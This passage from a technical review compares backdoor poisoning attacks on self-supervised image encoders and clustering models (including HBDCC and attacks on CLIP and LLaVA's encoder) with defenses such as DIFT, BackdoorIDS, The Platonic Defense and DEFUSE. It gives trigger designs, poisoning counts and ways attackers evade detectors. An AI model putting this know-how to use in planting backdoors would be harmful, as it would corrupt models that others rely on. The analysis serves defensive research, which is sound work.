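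The backdoor can carry over to a different downstream task. Wang and colleagues poisoned ImageNet-100 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on the resulting encoder. The trigger lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 45.8%. An attack that used labels, in the style of Saha and colleagues, lowered it from 69.5% to 47.8%, nearly the same drop.

All the experiments used CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, whose makers chose the classes first and then collected similar numbers of images for each. An attacker with cell images may face overlapping types, some common and some rare. If they poison more images than the chosen type contains, some of the poisoned images must be of other types. Wang and colleagues use CEM500K, a dataset of cell images, to motivate the attack but do not test it there. The attack would be more useful on such images than on everyday photographs, because an attacker could label a few hundred photographs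 by looking at them.

### Fine-tuning and PatchSearch

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) had found in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that retraining a whole encoder on clean labeled data removes almost all backdoors of this kind. One pass over the data cut BadEncoder's success rate on STL-10 from 99.8% to 12.7%. This defense requires no extra work from a victim who already planned to fine-tune.

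The defense worked less well against the no-label backdoor on CIFAR-10. After 30 passes over the labeled tenth of the data, the attack's success rate against SimCLR fell only from 99% to 83% with K-means selection and from 88% to 70% with contrastive selection. On ImageNet-100, 15 passes cut the rates from 40% to 4% with K-means and from 74% to 25% with contrastive selection. An attack that used labels still had a success rate of 68% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet-100 after the defense, so the resistance has little to do with the missing labels.

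This result may conflict with the earlier one because the two groups fine-tuned differently. Sha and colleagues found that large learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, help remove backdoors, while small ones preserve accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not report their learning rate. The earlier test also used an edited encoder, and a backdoor learned throughout pretraining may be harder to remove.

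PatchSearch was much more effective, reducing the success rate on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% for both selection methods, with clean accuracy above 61%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their backdoors resist the defense better than an attack with labels, which had a success rate of 1.7%. However, the difference is less than one percentage point, and accuracy on triggered images was about 56% in all three cases.

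Like the attacker, Tejankar and colleagues group the images with k-means in their defense, but they use 1,000 groups and an encoder trained on the poisoned data. The poisoned images are easy to find as a group because the attacker selects images that already lie close together and gives them all the same patch.

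## Attacks on models that cluster: HBDCC (2026)

HBDCC, a 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues, targets models that train by clustering and whose output is the clusters themselves, as in a service that sorts photographs by face. DeepCluster and SwAV also train by clustering, but they do it to produce an encoder, and researchers have hardly tested backdoors on this kind of pretraining. In the no-label attack, the attacker does the clustering, using k-means to choose which images to poison, and the victim then pretrains with an ordinary method such as SimCLR.

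### Few tests on DeepCluster and SwAV

The CorruptEncoder paper appears to contain the only published test of SwAV trained on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues pretrained SwAV for 200 passes over a poisoned 100-class subset of ImageNet. They write that the attack's success rate stayed high for every pretraining method they tried, but they show the SwAV result only in a chart, without giving the exact number.

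The result is plausible because SwAV learns to predict one crop's cluster from another crop. If one crop shows a dog and the other only the trigger, the network learns to assign the trigger to the dog's cluster. SwAV usually also trains on several extra small crops of each image, which probably give the attacker more such pairs. In a test by Caron and colleagues, these extra crops raised SwAV's ImageNet accuracy from 70.1% to 74.1%.

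No one seems to have published a test of a backdoor in DeepCluster, and the outcome is harder to predict. DeepCluster sorts ImageNet into 10,000 groups, so images with the same patch could end up in a group of their own. A downstream classifier might then fail to connect the patch with the target class.

Most attack papers don't test clustering-based methods. Saha and colleagues tried six pretraining methods and Chen and colleagues tried four, but none used clustering. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* does cover SwAV, but its attacker edits an encoder that has already been trained, so the experiment doesn't show how SwAV's training responds to poisoned data. This gap matters because Goyal and colleagues used SwAV on a billion unfiltered Instagram images.

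Earlier attacks on clustering were not backdoors, because they planted no trigger. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, used a generative network to make inputs that an already trained model clusters wrongly, and reduced the performance of Face++, a commercial face-clustering service. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, poisoned the data of conventional algorithms such as HDBSCAN.

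### Contrastive clustering and its two losses

The main victim in the HBDCC experiments is the model from *Contrastive Clustering* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which learns features and clusters at the same time. A shared network extracts features from two altered copies of each image. One small network turns these features into a representation $z$, and another turns them into a probability for each of $K$ clusters. After training, the model assigns each image to its most probable cluster, so there is no downstream classifier.

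The probability lists for a batch of images form a table with one row per image and one column per cluster, so each column gives each image's probability of belonging to that cluster. The model applies one contrastive loss to the images and another to the columns.

The instance-level loss, $L_{\text{ins}}$, is SimCLR's, applied to the representations $z$.

The cluster-level loss has the same form but compares columns. If $c_k$ is the column of cluster $k$ for the first copies and $c_k'$ the one for the second copies, then

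$$\hat\ell_k = -\log\frac{\exp(s(c_k, c_k')/\tau)}{\sum_{v\neq c_k}\exp(s(c_k, v)/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{clu}} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat\ell_k+\hat\ell_k'\big) - H(\bar y) - H(\bar y')$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $v$ runs over all $2K$ columns except $c_k$. The term $\hat\ell_k'$ is the same loss computed for $c_k'$, $\bar y$ and $\bar y'$ are the average probability lists for the first and second copies, and $H$ is entropy. A cluster should contain the same images whichever copies the model processes, and different images from the other clusters. The entropy terms reward spreading the batch evenly, which stops the model from putting everything in one cluster. Training minimizes $L_{\text{ins}} + L_{\text{clu}}$.

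For example, a model might sort two dogs and two ships into two clusters. If the dogs belong to the first cluster with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and the ships with 0.1 and 0.2, the columns are (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8), and their similarity is 0.33. If every probability were 0.5, the columns would be identical and the loss higher. The cluster-level loss therefore pushes the model toward clear-cut assignments.

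### Does the model learn the trigger twice?

Zhou and colleagues argue that both losses help the attacker. At the instance level, the model learns to detect the patch because the patch makes the two copies of an image easy to match, as in attacks on encoders. Poisoned images then have similar features and tend to get similar cluster probabilities. At the cluster level, training rewards the model for assigning both copies to the same cluster, which stabilizes the link between patch and cluster.

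The first half of this argument fits Saha and colleagues' finding that their attack seems to need the patch in both copies. The second half is untested, because Zhou and colleagues never trained a poisoned model with only one of the losses. Such a test would have been practical on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, because Li, Hu and colleagues had already trained clean models on it with one loss at a time. Accuracy was 88.8% with the instance-level loss alone, using k-means to form the clusters, and 89.2% with the cluster-level loss alone, compared with 89.3% with both.

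### Scoring a clustering

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, and cluster 7 may hold dogs in one run and ships in the next. To calculate accuracy, the evaluator first has to match clusters to classes. *Deep Embedded K-Means Clustering* (2021) gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_m \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g_i = m(c_i)\}$$

where $g_i$ is the true class of image $i$, $c_i$ its cluster, and $m$ any one-to-one matching. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one.

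Two other measures need no matching. Normalized mutual information (NMI) is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(G;C)}{H(G)+H(C)}$$

where $G$ stands for the classes and $C$ for the clusters. It is 0 if the clusters reveal nothing about the classes and 1 if each determines the other. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) checks, for each pair of images, whether clusters and classes agree on keeping the two together or apart, and corrects for agreement by chance. It ranges from −1 to 1, as *DeepDPM* (2022) notes. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports both alongside accuracy as a cross-check, which turns out to be useful for HBDCC too.

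### Results at 5% to 20% poisoning

Zhou and colleagues used ImageNet-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds), each with about 1,300 images per class. The trigger is a visible patch like the ones Saha and colleagues used. The attack is called "hidden" only because the model behaves normally until the patch appears.

In the main experiments, each class has its own patch, which the attacker pastes at a random place on some of that class's training images. At test time, every image gets the patch of a class other than its own. The table shows accuracy on clean images, then on triggered ones.

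| Poisoning rate | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% → 89.0% | 36.6% → 36.5% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| 5% | 88.9% → 86.8% | 40.5% → 16.7% | 78.7% → 9.3% |
| 10% | 88.4% → 73.3% | 25.1% → 10.1% | 76.5% → 10.4% |
| 15% | 88.8% → 61.8% | 37.2% → 9.6% | 75.1% → 9.6% |
| 20% | 90.2% → 58.4% | 35.1% → 7.2% | 74.5% → 8.4% |

In the first row, the patches barely affect a clean model, so the later drops come from poisoned training. The poisoning rates are high compared with the 0.5% or 1% common in attacks on encoders, but the datasets are small. For both ImageNet-10 and STL-10, 5% is 650 images, about as many as Saha and colleagues poisoned.

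Clean accuracy mostly stays near that of the clean model, but on ImageNet-Dogs at 10% it is 11.5 points lower, at 25.1%. NMI and ARI on the same clean images fall by only about one point each, so the accuracy figure may be a misprint.

### An accuracy that is too low

Three of the four STL-10 models scored below 10% on triggered images, which is impossible under the standard definition of clustering accuracy with ten clusters and ten classes. That definition uses whichever matching of clusters to classes gives the highest accuracy. Shifting any matching by one class at a time, so that the first cluster stands for airplanes, then birds, then cars and so on, produces ten matchings. Each image counts as correct in exactly one of them, so the ten accuracies add up to 100% and the highest is at least 10%.

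The remaining figure, 10.4%, is just above this limit but doesn't fit the definition either. Because STL-10's classes are equal in size, accuracy under the best matching can be exactly 10% only if every cluster contains equal numbers of all ten classes. NMI would then be zero, and at 10.4% accuracy it should still be close to zero, but Zhou and colleagues report an NMI of 43.6%. In the comparison by Li, Hu and colleagues, an older clustering method called DAC had a lower NMI of 36.6% on STL-10, with an accuracy of 47.0%.

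The most likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues matched clusters to classes once, on clean images, and kept that matching for the triggered ones. Accuracy then measures how many images stay in their class's usual cluster, and it can fall to zero. Suppose a model sorts clean images of ships, cats and dogs perfectly, and the triggers send all ships to the cat cluster, all cats to the dog cluster and all dogs to the ship cluster. Accuracy is 0% with the old matching but would be 100% if the clusters were matched again. NMI and ARI stay at 1 because the images are still grouped perfectly by class.

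Zhou and colleagues say they follow the standard protocol, and they do not mention a fixed matching. But they attribute the STL-10 result to damage to the "label-to-cluster alignment", which fits this reading. A mistake in the calculation is also possible.

A fixed matching is a sensible choice for a backdoor, since someone who has named a cluster "ships" wants ships to go there. But Zhou and colleagues interpret scores near 10% in the results at 20% poisoning as evidence that the model groups images at random, and such scores don't show this when the matching is fixed.

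NMI shows the damage to the groups more clearly. At 10% poisoning, it fell from 85.9% on clean images to 55.7% on triggered ones for ImageNet-10, from 40.6% to 6.4% for ImageNet-Dogs, and from 68.5% to 43.6% for STL-10. The trigger almost destroys the grouping of dog breeds. On STL-10, many images seem to move to the wrong cluster together with others of their class.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many triggered images are assigned to the cluster of the class whose patch they carry, so the experiments show that the attacker can disrupt the clustering but not that the attacker can choose an image's cluster.

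### An attacker without labels who knows the classes

Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to labels. But an attacker who gives each class its own patch has to know which training images belong to which class, and must also recognize the class of a test image to pick a mismatched patch for it. Zhou and colleagues reply that they used the classes only to define the poisoned groups and evaluate the attack. They are right that the victim trains without labels, but the attacker in these experiments still has class information.

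The algorithm as written in the HBDCC paper describes a different attacker, who draws the groups of images to poison from the whole dataset, regardless of class. The paper reports no results for that version. It would probably be much weaker, since Saha et al. and Wang et al. both found that a patch on randomly chosen images has little effect. The attacker could form the groups by clustering, as the no-label attacker does, but this would work badly on ImageNet-Dogs, where even the clean model puts only 37% of images in the right cluster.

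Zhou and colleagues also tried poisoning a single class of ImageNet-10, which requires the attacker to recognize only that class. Accuracy on triggered images from other classes was 80.5%, compared with 73.3% when they poisoned all classes. They conclude that poisoning more classes does more damage.

Their test of different triggers weakens that conclusion. With three patches, each used to poison a single class at a rate of 10%, accuracy on triggered images was 77.9%, 73.2% and 83.1%. The strongest patch did as much damage as poisoning all ten classes, and more when measured by ARI (47.7%, compared with 51.7% for all ten classes). If the 10% rate refers to the whole dataset, as Zhou and colleagues define it, this attacker put the patch on every image of the class.

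### Other victims and other triggers

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on three more contrastive clustering models, trained on ImageNet-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. VTCC, from *Vision Transformer for Contrastive Clustering* (2022), uses a transformer with the same two kinds of loss. SACC adds stronger augmentations, and PCLC applies the losses at several depths of the network. The table compares a clean model on clean images with a poisoned model on images containing the trigger.

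| Model | NMI | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Clustering | 86.2% → 55.7% | 82.5% → 51.7% | 89.5% → 73.3% |
| VTCC | 85.0% → 23.0% | 81.7% → 5.2% | 89.4% → 28.8% |
| SACC | 87.7% → 45.9% | 84.3% → 40.5% | 90.5% → 65.6% |
| PCLC | 88.5% → 71.9% | 84.9% → 50.6% | 90.7% → 70.9% |

Zhou and colleagues do not report how well the poisoned versions of the three additional models handle clean images. Some of the decline, especially for VTCC, could therefore come from general damage from the poisoning rather than from a backdoor.

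The HBDCC paper calls PCLC the most robust of the three and suggests that better representations offer some protection. But the original Contrastive Clustering model kept slightly higher accuracy and ARI than PCLC, so the evidence is weak.

The attack needs no knowledge of the victim's model, because the patches are random patterns that the attacker does not adapt to any network. On ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered images varied with patch width, from 82.9% at 40 pixels to 73.3% at 50 and 79.4% at 60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that augmentations weaken a small patch and that a large one hides too much of the object.

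Less visible triggers were less effective. A blended picture, a wave pattern, a slight warp and a frequency pattern each left accuracy on triggered images between 81.7% and 85.8%, only 3 to 6 points below accuracy on clean images. The frequency pattern was the weakest, possibly in part because the standard training recipe for ImageNet-10 includes blur, which also weakens CTRL.

### A defense that needs a clean model

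Zhou and colleagues propose a distillation defense in which the student starts as the poisoned model and learns from a clean teacher. In the version that Saha and colleagues tested, the backdoored encoder was the teacher. The student trains for 50 passes on clean images, minimizing the two clustering losses and a third loss that measures how much its cluster probabilities differ from the teacher's. The clean images make up about 10% of the dataset, and someone has to check them by hand.

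On triggered ImageNet-10 images, this raised accuracy from 73.3% to 85.8% and NMI from 55.7% to 78.6%.

The defense requires a teacher, a clustering model trained without poisoned images, but a defender who has one can use it instead of the poisoned model. The clean model in the main experiments scored 89.0% on triggered images, better than the repaired one. The defense would make sense if the teacher were weaker than the poisoned model on ordinary images, for example because it had trained only on the hand-checked tenth of the data. Zhou and colleagues do not say what data the teacher trained on. They also do not report the repaired model's clean accuracy, or any results for the defense on STL-10 or ImageNet-Dogs, where the attack lowered accuracy most.

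## How the attackers' assumptions compare and what they mean for a defender

The table lists what the attacker needed in the main experiments on each attack.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Knows of the target class | Chooses target beforehand | Poisoning rate | Number of poisons | Must know of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Images posted online | About 650 images | Yes | 0.5% | 650 | Nothing |
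| Carlini and Terzis | Captioned images posted online | Captions that name it | Yes | 0.01% | 300 | That it uses captions |
| PoisonedEncoder (backdoor version) | Added images | 50 reference images | Yes | 1% | 500 | That it crops at random |
| CorruptEncoder | Added images | 3 reference images | Yes | 0.5% | 650 | That it crops at random |
| Noisy Alignment | Added images | About 650 reference images | Yes | 0.5% | 650 | That it crops at random |
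| CTRL | Some training images | 500–1,300 images | Yes | 1% | 500–1,300 | Nothing, but blur can defeat it |
| BLTO | Some training images | 500–1,300 images | Yes | 1% | 500–1,300 | Likely augmentations, similar data |
| No-label backdoor | A copy of the whole dataset | Nothing | No | 0.6–6% | 700–2,700 | Nothing |
| HBDCC | Some training images | The class of every poisoned image | Only disruption shown | 5–20% | 650–2,600 | Nothing |
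| *BadEncoder* | The finished encoder | 1 reference image | Yes | None | None | Nothing about the downstream stage |

The later model editing attacks need much the same as BadEncoder, though INACTIVE's attacker must also know the augmentations that the encoder's maker used.

### No single scale from weak to strong

One attacker is clearly weaker than another if they need no more in any column and less in at least one. A few pairs can be ranked this way. BLTO's attacker needs everything that CTRL's does, plus a large sample of similar data and a guess at the augmentations. CorruptEncoder's attacker needs only three pictures of the class, while Noisy Alignment's had about 650, and the two are otherwise alike.

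Most pairs of attacks have no overall ranking, because one attacker may need less control but more data than the other. Of the three attackers compared here, the one in Saha and colleagues' work needs the least control, since they only post images. The no-label attacker has to get a victim to download a doctored dataset, and BadEncoder's attacker has to supply the model itself. But the attacker who posts images needs about 650 images from the target class, while BadEncoder's needs one and the no-label attacker needs none.

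Wang and colleagues call the no-label scenario "the most restrictive setting", which is true of labels but not of access to data. BadEncoder needs only one image from the target class, but Wang and colleagues include it among the earlier attacks that they say require poisoning many samples from that class.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker gains. The no-label attacker cannot choose the target, and this more modest aim partly explains the attack's lower requirements.

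Which assumption is realistic depends on where the victim gets its data or encoder. A company that scrapes images from the web and trains on them is exposed to people who post images. A laboratory that downloads a dataset from an unofficial mirror is also exposed to whoever runs the mirror. Someone who downloads a trained encoder is exposed to its supplier, and indirectly to anyone who poisoned the supplier's data.

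### From rates to counts

Three poisoning rates from the table look very different until one converts them to numbers of images.

| Attack | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.01% | 300 of 3 million |
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | 650 of about 130,000 |
| HBDCC on ImageNet-10 | 10% | 1,300 of 13,000 |

The highest poisoning rate is a thousand times the lowest, but the highest number of poisons is only a little over four times the lowest. Most of the difference in rates comes from dataset size. Carlini and Terzis's 300 poisons worked about equally well among 50,000 pairs (0.6%) and among 3 million (0.01%).

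The poisoning rate alone doesn't show what share of the target class the attacker controls. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images is a tenth of one class, while in ImageNet-100 it is a whole class.

Carlini and Terzis give the lowest of their three backdoor poisoning rates as 0.0005%, but that rate is 150 of 3 million pairs, which is 0.005%.

The number of poisons is a better guide to the attacker's effort than the poisoning rate, but it is still a rough one. Pasting a patch takes no skill, while CorruptEncoder's designers traced objects by hand, so 650 poisons can take very different amounts of work. The rate is more useful for estimating how long a defender would have to search. Someone who inspects images at random would look at about 10,000 pairs before finding one of Carlini and Terzis's poisons, about 200 images for one of Saha and colleagues' and about 10 for one of HBDCC's.

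### Filtering the training data

Whoever trains the encoder can look for poisoned examples before or during training. PatchSearch did this in 2023, but only for patch triggers. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a filter designed without assumptions about what the trigger looks like.

ASSET trains a detector in two opposing steps. One lowers a loss on a small set of images known to be clean, and the other raises the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, but nothing offsets the second step for poisoned images, so those end up with a high loss. When poisoned images are rare, the second step outweighs the first, and clean images get a high loss too. ASSET therefore runs an inner round that picks out the most suspicious images, and the outer round raises the loss only on those.

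Pan and colleagues compared their detector, ASSET, with older detectors that they adapted to unlabeled data. Each older detector found less than 26% of the poisons on average, and Pan and colleagues report an average detection rate for ASSET 69.3% higher than the best of them. To use ASSET, a defender needs the full training set and some clean images, but no labels. The method assumes that at most half the data is poisoned. They left out CLIP because its captions are a form of supervision.

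DIFT, the 2026 defense by Zhu and colleagues, filters while the encoder is still training. It relies on the tight cluster that poisoned images tend to form.

1. After each pass over the data, measure how far each image's representation is from its $k$-th nearest neighbor. The images with the smallest distances are the candidates.
2. Compare the candidates with ten clean images from each class. An ordinary image in a dense region lies near the clean images of some class, and a poison tends to lie farther from all of them.
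3. Repeat this after later passes, keeping only the images that turn up every time, until the set stops changing.
4. Add the images that closely resemble the ones already found.
5. Train the encoder briefly to break up the cluster, then continue normal training on the remaining images.

The fifth step minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\|x_i-x_j\|^2+\epsilon}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\|x_i\|^2$$

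where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the representations of the detected poisons. The first term pushes them apart and the second keeps them from growing without limit. The constant $\epsilon$ only keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This step turned out to be essential. Without it, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, so dropping the poisons partway through training does not make the encoder forget the trigger.

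The table gives attack success rates for CTRL's trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%. The ranges cover SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL.

| Dataset | No defense | DBSCAN filter, then retraining | Same, plus pruning | DIFT | Accuracy lost with DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–99% | 47–52% | 13–28% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96% | 63–75% | 30–35% | 0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 points |
| ImageNet-100 | 49–67% | 37–49% | 19–28% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 points |

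DIFT performs far better, though the DBSCAN filter's results depend a lot on its settings and had been much better in Li, Pang and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10.

The need for ten clean images per class is a bigger problem. For ImageNet-100, someone must check 1,000 images and sort them by class. A company training on a billion uncurated photographs has no list of classes to sort images into. Zhu and colleagues also tested only a 1% poisoning rate, and their theoretical argument for why poisoned images cluster gets weaker as the rate falls.

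Huang, Erfani and colleagues' detector for CLIP looks for unusually isolated images, the opposite of a cluster. The two approaches are compatible because the poisoning rates differ. A random batch of 1,024 images contains about ten poisoned images at a rate of 1%, enough to form a cluster, but only 0.1 on average at 0.01%. A defender who doesn't know the rate can't be sure which sign to look for.

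### Checking inputs by masking them

A victim who has only downloaded an encoder has no training data to filter. They can examine the encoder itself. DECREE (2023) does this by reconstructing a trigger and measuring its size, but DRUPE evades that check. The 2026 defenses instead check the encoder's input images.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gradually covers each incoming image and tracks how its representation changes. Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a white square that makes the encoder represent it as a truck. Covering parts of the dog changes the representation little, because the square dominates it. Once the mask covers the square, the representation changes abruptly. The representation of a clean photograph changes gradually as more of the image is covered.

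BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, stopping after three quarters. It then measures how much the first $k$ representations differ from one another:

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of representations $i$ and $j$, and $k$ is 5 by default. DBSCAN then groups the whole sequence, using a multiple of $\tilde P$ as the distance within which two points count as neighbors. If it finds more than one group, the defense flags the image. A triggered image starts with a very small $\tilde P$, so the later jump easily splits its sequence in two.

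The method needs no clean images and no extra training. Huang and colleagues tested it against BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP and BadVision, on inputs of which 5% carried a trigger. BadVision attacks the image encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
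| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | not applicable (captions) |

The defense works better against DRUPE than its detection rate suggests, because about half of the triggered images it missed did not set off the backdoor.

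BackdoorIDS's main weakness is false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 images carried BadEncoder's trigger, it would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 165 clean images, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. In ordinary use, triggers are presumably much rarer than one in twenty, and nearly all alarms would be false. Huang and colleagues report that a larger $k$ brings false alarms close to zero and still catches many more triggers than older methods, so the default setting looks like a poor choice for most users.

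The method has to encode nearly 200 copies of every image. On a single GPU, this took 0.03 seconds per image for a small encoder and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5. The method also stopped detecting BadCLIP's triggers in heavily compressed JPEG images.

### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* compares the suspect encoder with other encoders that the defender trusts. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If two trusted encoders represent a picture as a dog and the suspect encoder represents it as a truck, the defender has reason to suspect a backdoor.

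Different encoders produce lists of numbers that one can't compare directly, so the defender trains a transformer to translate them into a common space. The default references are DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, both publicly available. The transformer outputs an energy $E$, which is low when the encoders agree:

$$-E = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h^s, h^{r_k}) + \beta$$

Here $h^s$ is the translated representation from the suspect encoder, $h^{r_k}$ is the one from the $k$-th of $K$ references, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The transformer is trained on matching sets, in which all the representations come from one image, and mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's representation comes from a different image. Training requires clean images but no poisoned images or labels.

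A second version repairs representations instead of flagging images. It adds noise to the suspect encoder's representation of a clean image and learns to recover the original representation using the references. When an image contains the trigger, the references move the repaired representation closer to what the image shows.

The paper tests the repair on seven attacks against an encoder for ImageNet. Five are data poisoning attacks (Saha and colleagues' patch, CorruptEncoder, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment) and two are model editing attacks (BadEncoder and DRUPE). The repair lowered the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Noisy Alignment kept the highest success rate, at 18%, while every other attack ended below 4%. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero.

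These backdoors were unusually strong. Without a defense, all seven attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time, whereas Saha and colleagues' patch sent only about 2% of triggered images to the target class in their own run on the full ImageNet. The threat model in *The Platonic Defense* also lets the attacker control pretraining, which someone who posts images cannot do. A weaker backdoor does less damage but may also cause less disagreement with the references, and these tests don't show how well the defense handles one.

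The paper offers a proof that detection should work, based on the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \;\geq\; I(Z^s; Z^r)$$

for an ideal energy function. The right side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's representation $Z^s$ and those of the references, $Z^r$. The more the encoders have in common, the larger the gap. But "mismatched" here means that the suspect encoder's representation comes from a random other image, and a backdoor's target isn't random. If the trigger makes a Doberman look like a Rottweiler, the disagreement may be much smaller than the average on which the proof relies.

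The attack's success also depends on the references. In one experiment with four references, the attacker had planted the backdoor in some of them as well. Corrupting one usually did no harm, but when that one was SigLIP2, the attack succeeded 25.7% of the time. When both default references, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, were corrupted, it succeeded 70.3% of the time.

A defender who trusts DINOv2 could instead build the classifier on it. The defense makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the reference encoders can't, or when a larger system already depends on that encoder's particular representations, as many vision-language models depend on CLIP's.

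### Redrawing the image

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) detects triggers by generating an image from the encoder's representation and comparing it with the original. If a photograph of a laptop carries a trigger for "banana", the encoder represents it as a banana, so the generated image shows bananas and doesn't match the photograph.

For the generator they take Stable Diffusion XL, which normally works from text, and retrain a small part of it to accept the suspect encoder's representations. They used clean images from 900 ImageNet classes for this. A representation keeps little detail, so the drawing never matches the original pixel by pixel. DEFUSE therefore compares the two with DINOv2:

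$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder, $G$ the generator and $\phi$ DINOv2. By default, the defense flags an image if the score is below 0.1.

In the main test, DEFUSE caught between 76% and 98% of triggered images across seven attacks, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged were triggered. Both figures were lowest for CTRL and highest for the caption attack by Carlini and Terzis. DEFUSE caught 93% of BadEncoder's triggered images and 80% of DRUPE's. The isolation detector for CLIP matched DEFUSE on the caption attack but did no better than chance on the patch attack, CTRL and BLTO.

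The main test seems to have used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes the precision look better than it would be in practice. If so, the reported figures for the patch attack imply that DEFUSE wrongly flags about 20% of clean images. If 100 of 10,000 images were triggered, it would flag 85 of them and nearly 2,000 clean ones.

Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test in which 1% of the data carried a trigger and each defense could remove at most 10% of the data. The table gives the attack success rates after each defense. The "classifier" is an extra detector that the defender trains with the help of 10,000 clean images, an idea borrowed from PatchSearch.

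| Attack | No defense | DEFUSE | DEFUSE with classifier | PatchSearch with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 51.2% | 49.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 87.9% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 93.0% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 76.2% |

DEFUSE alone stopped only the caption attack. With the classifier it stopped all four, but then the defender needs 10,000 clean images, and Chen and colleagues criticize earlier defenses for this kind of requirement. PatchSearch did nearly as well against the first two attacks with the same help. The BadEncoder row is also hard to apply, since a victim who downloads an edited encoder never sees the images the attacker used to edit it.

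Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE against an attacker who knows about it and adds faint noise to make the drawing resemble the original. This lowered the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one, to 0.78. Adding random noise to the image before checking it raised the AUROC back to 0.90. Poisoning up to 3.3% of the images used to retrain the generator had little effect.

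### Can one method stop both kinds of attack?

Poisoned and edited encoders both give a triggered image a representation that doesn't fit what the image shows. Defenders can look for this mismatch without knowing how the backdoor got there. The table lists what the four 2026 defenses require and which attacks their designers tested them against.

| Defense | Defender must have | Tested on poisoned encoders | Tested on edited encoders |
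|---|---|---|---|
| DIFT | Training data, ten clean images per class | Yes | No |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder and one input | No, in the main tests | Yes |
| *The Platonic Defense* | The encoder, clean images, trusted encoders | Yes | Yes |
| DEFUSE | The encoder, clean images, an image generator, DINOv2 | Yes | Yes |

*The Platonic Defense* gives the best evidence that one method can handle both. DEFUSE detects both kinds when triggered images are common, but its harder test suggests that it would perform poorly when such images are rare. The two papers share several researchers, who had also designed Noisy Alignment. Neither paper compares its method with the other's or tests the no-label backdoor.

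Both methods also assume that DINOv2 has no backdoor. If an attacker had backdoored it with the same trigger, DINOv2 would represent both the triggered laptop photograph and DEFUSE's drawing as bananas, and the two would match. An attacker who posts poisoned images can't choose who collects them, so the same images could in principle end up in the training data of both the suspect encoder and its reference.

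Checking inputs leaves the backdoor in place, so the defender has to check every image for as long as the encoder is in use. A developer who holds the training data can filter out the poisoned examples once and pass on a cleaner encoder to everyone who downloads it. But those who download it can't verify that the data was filtered, and filtering doesn't protect them if the supplier is the attacker.

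## Which attack was first, and first at what

Five groups of researchers claim to have been first with some kind of backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. Two of the claims, from May and August 2021, have almost the same scope, so they can't both be right as worded.

| Source | Date | Claim to be first | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
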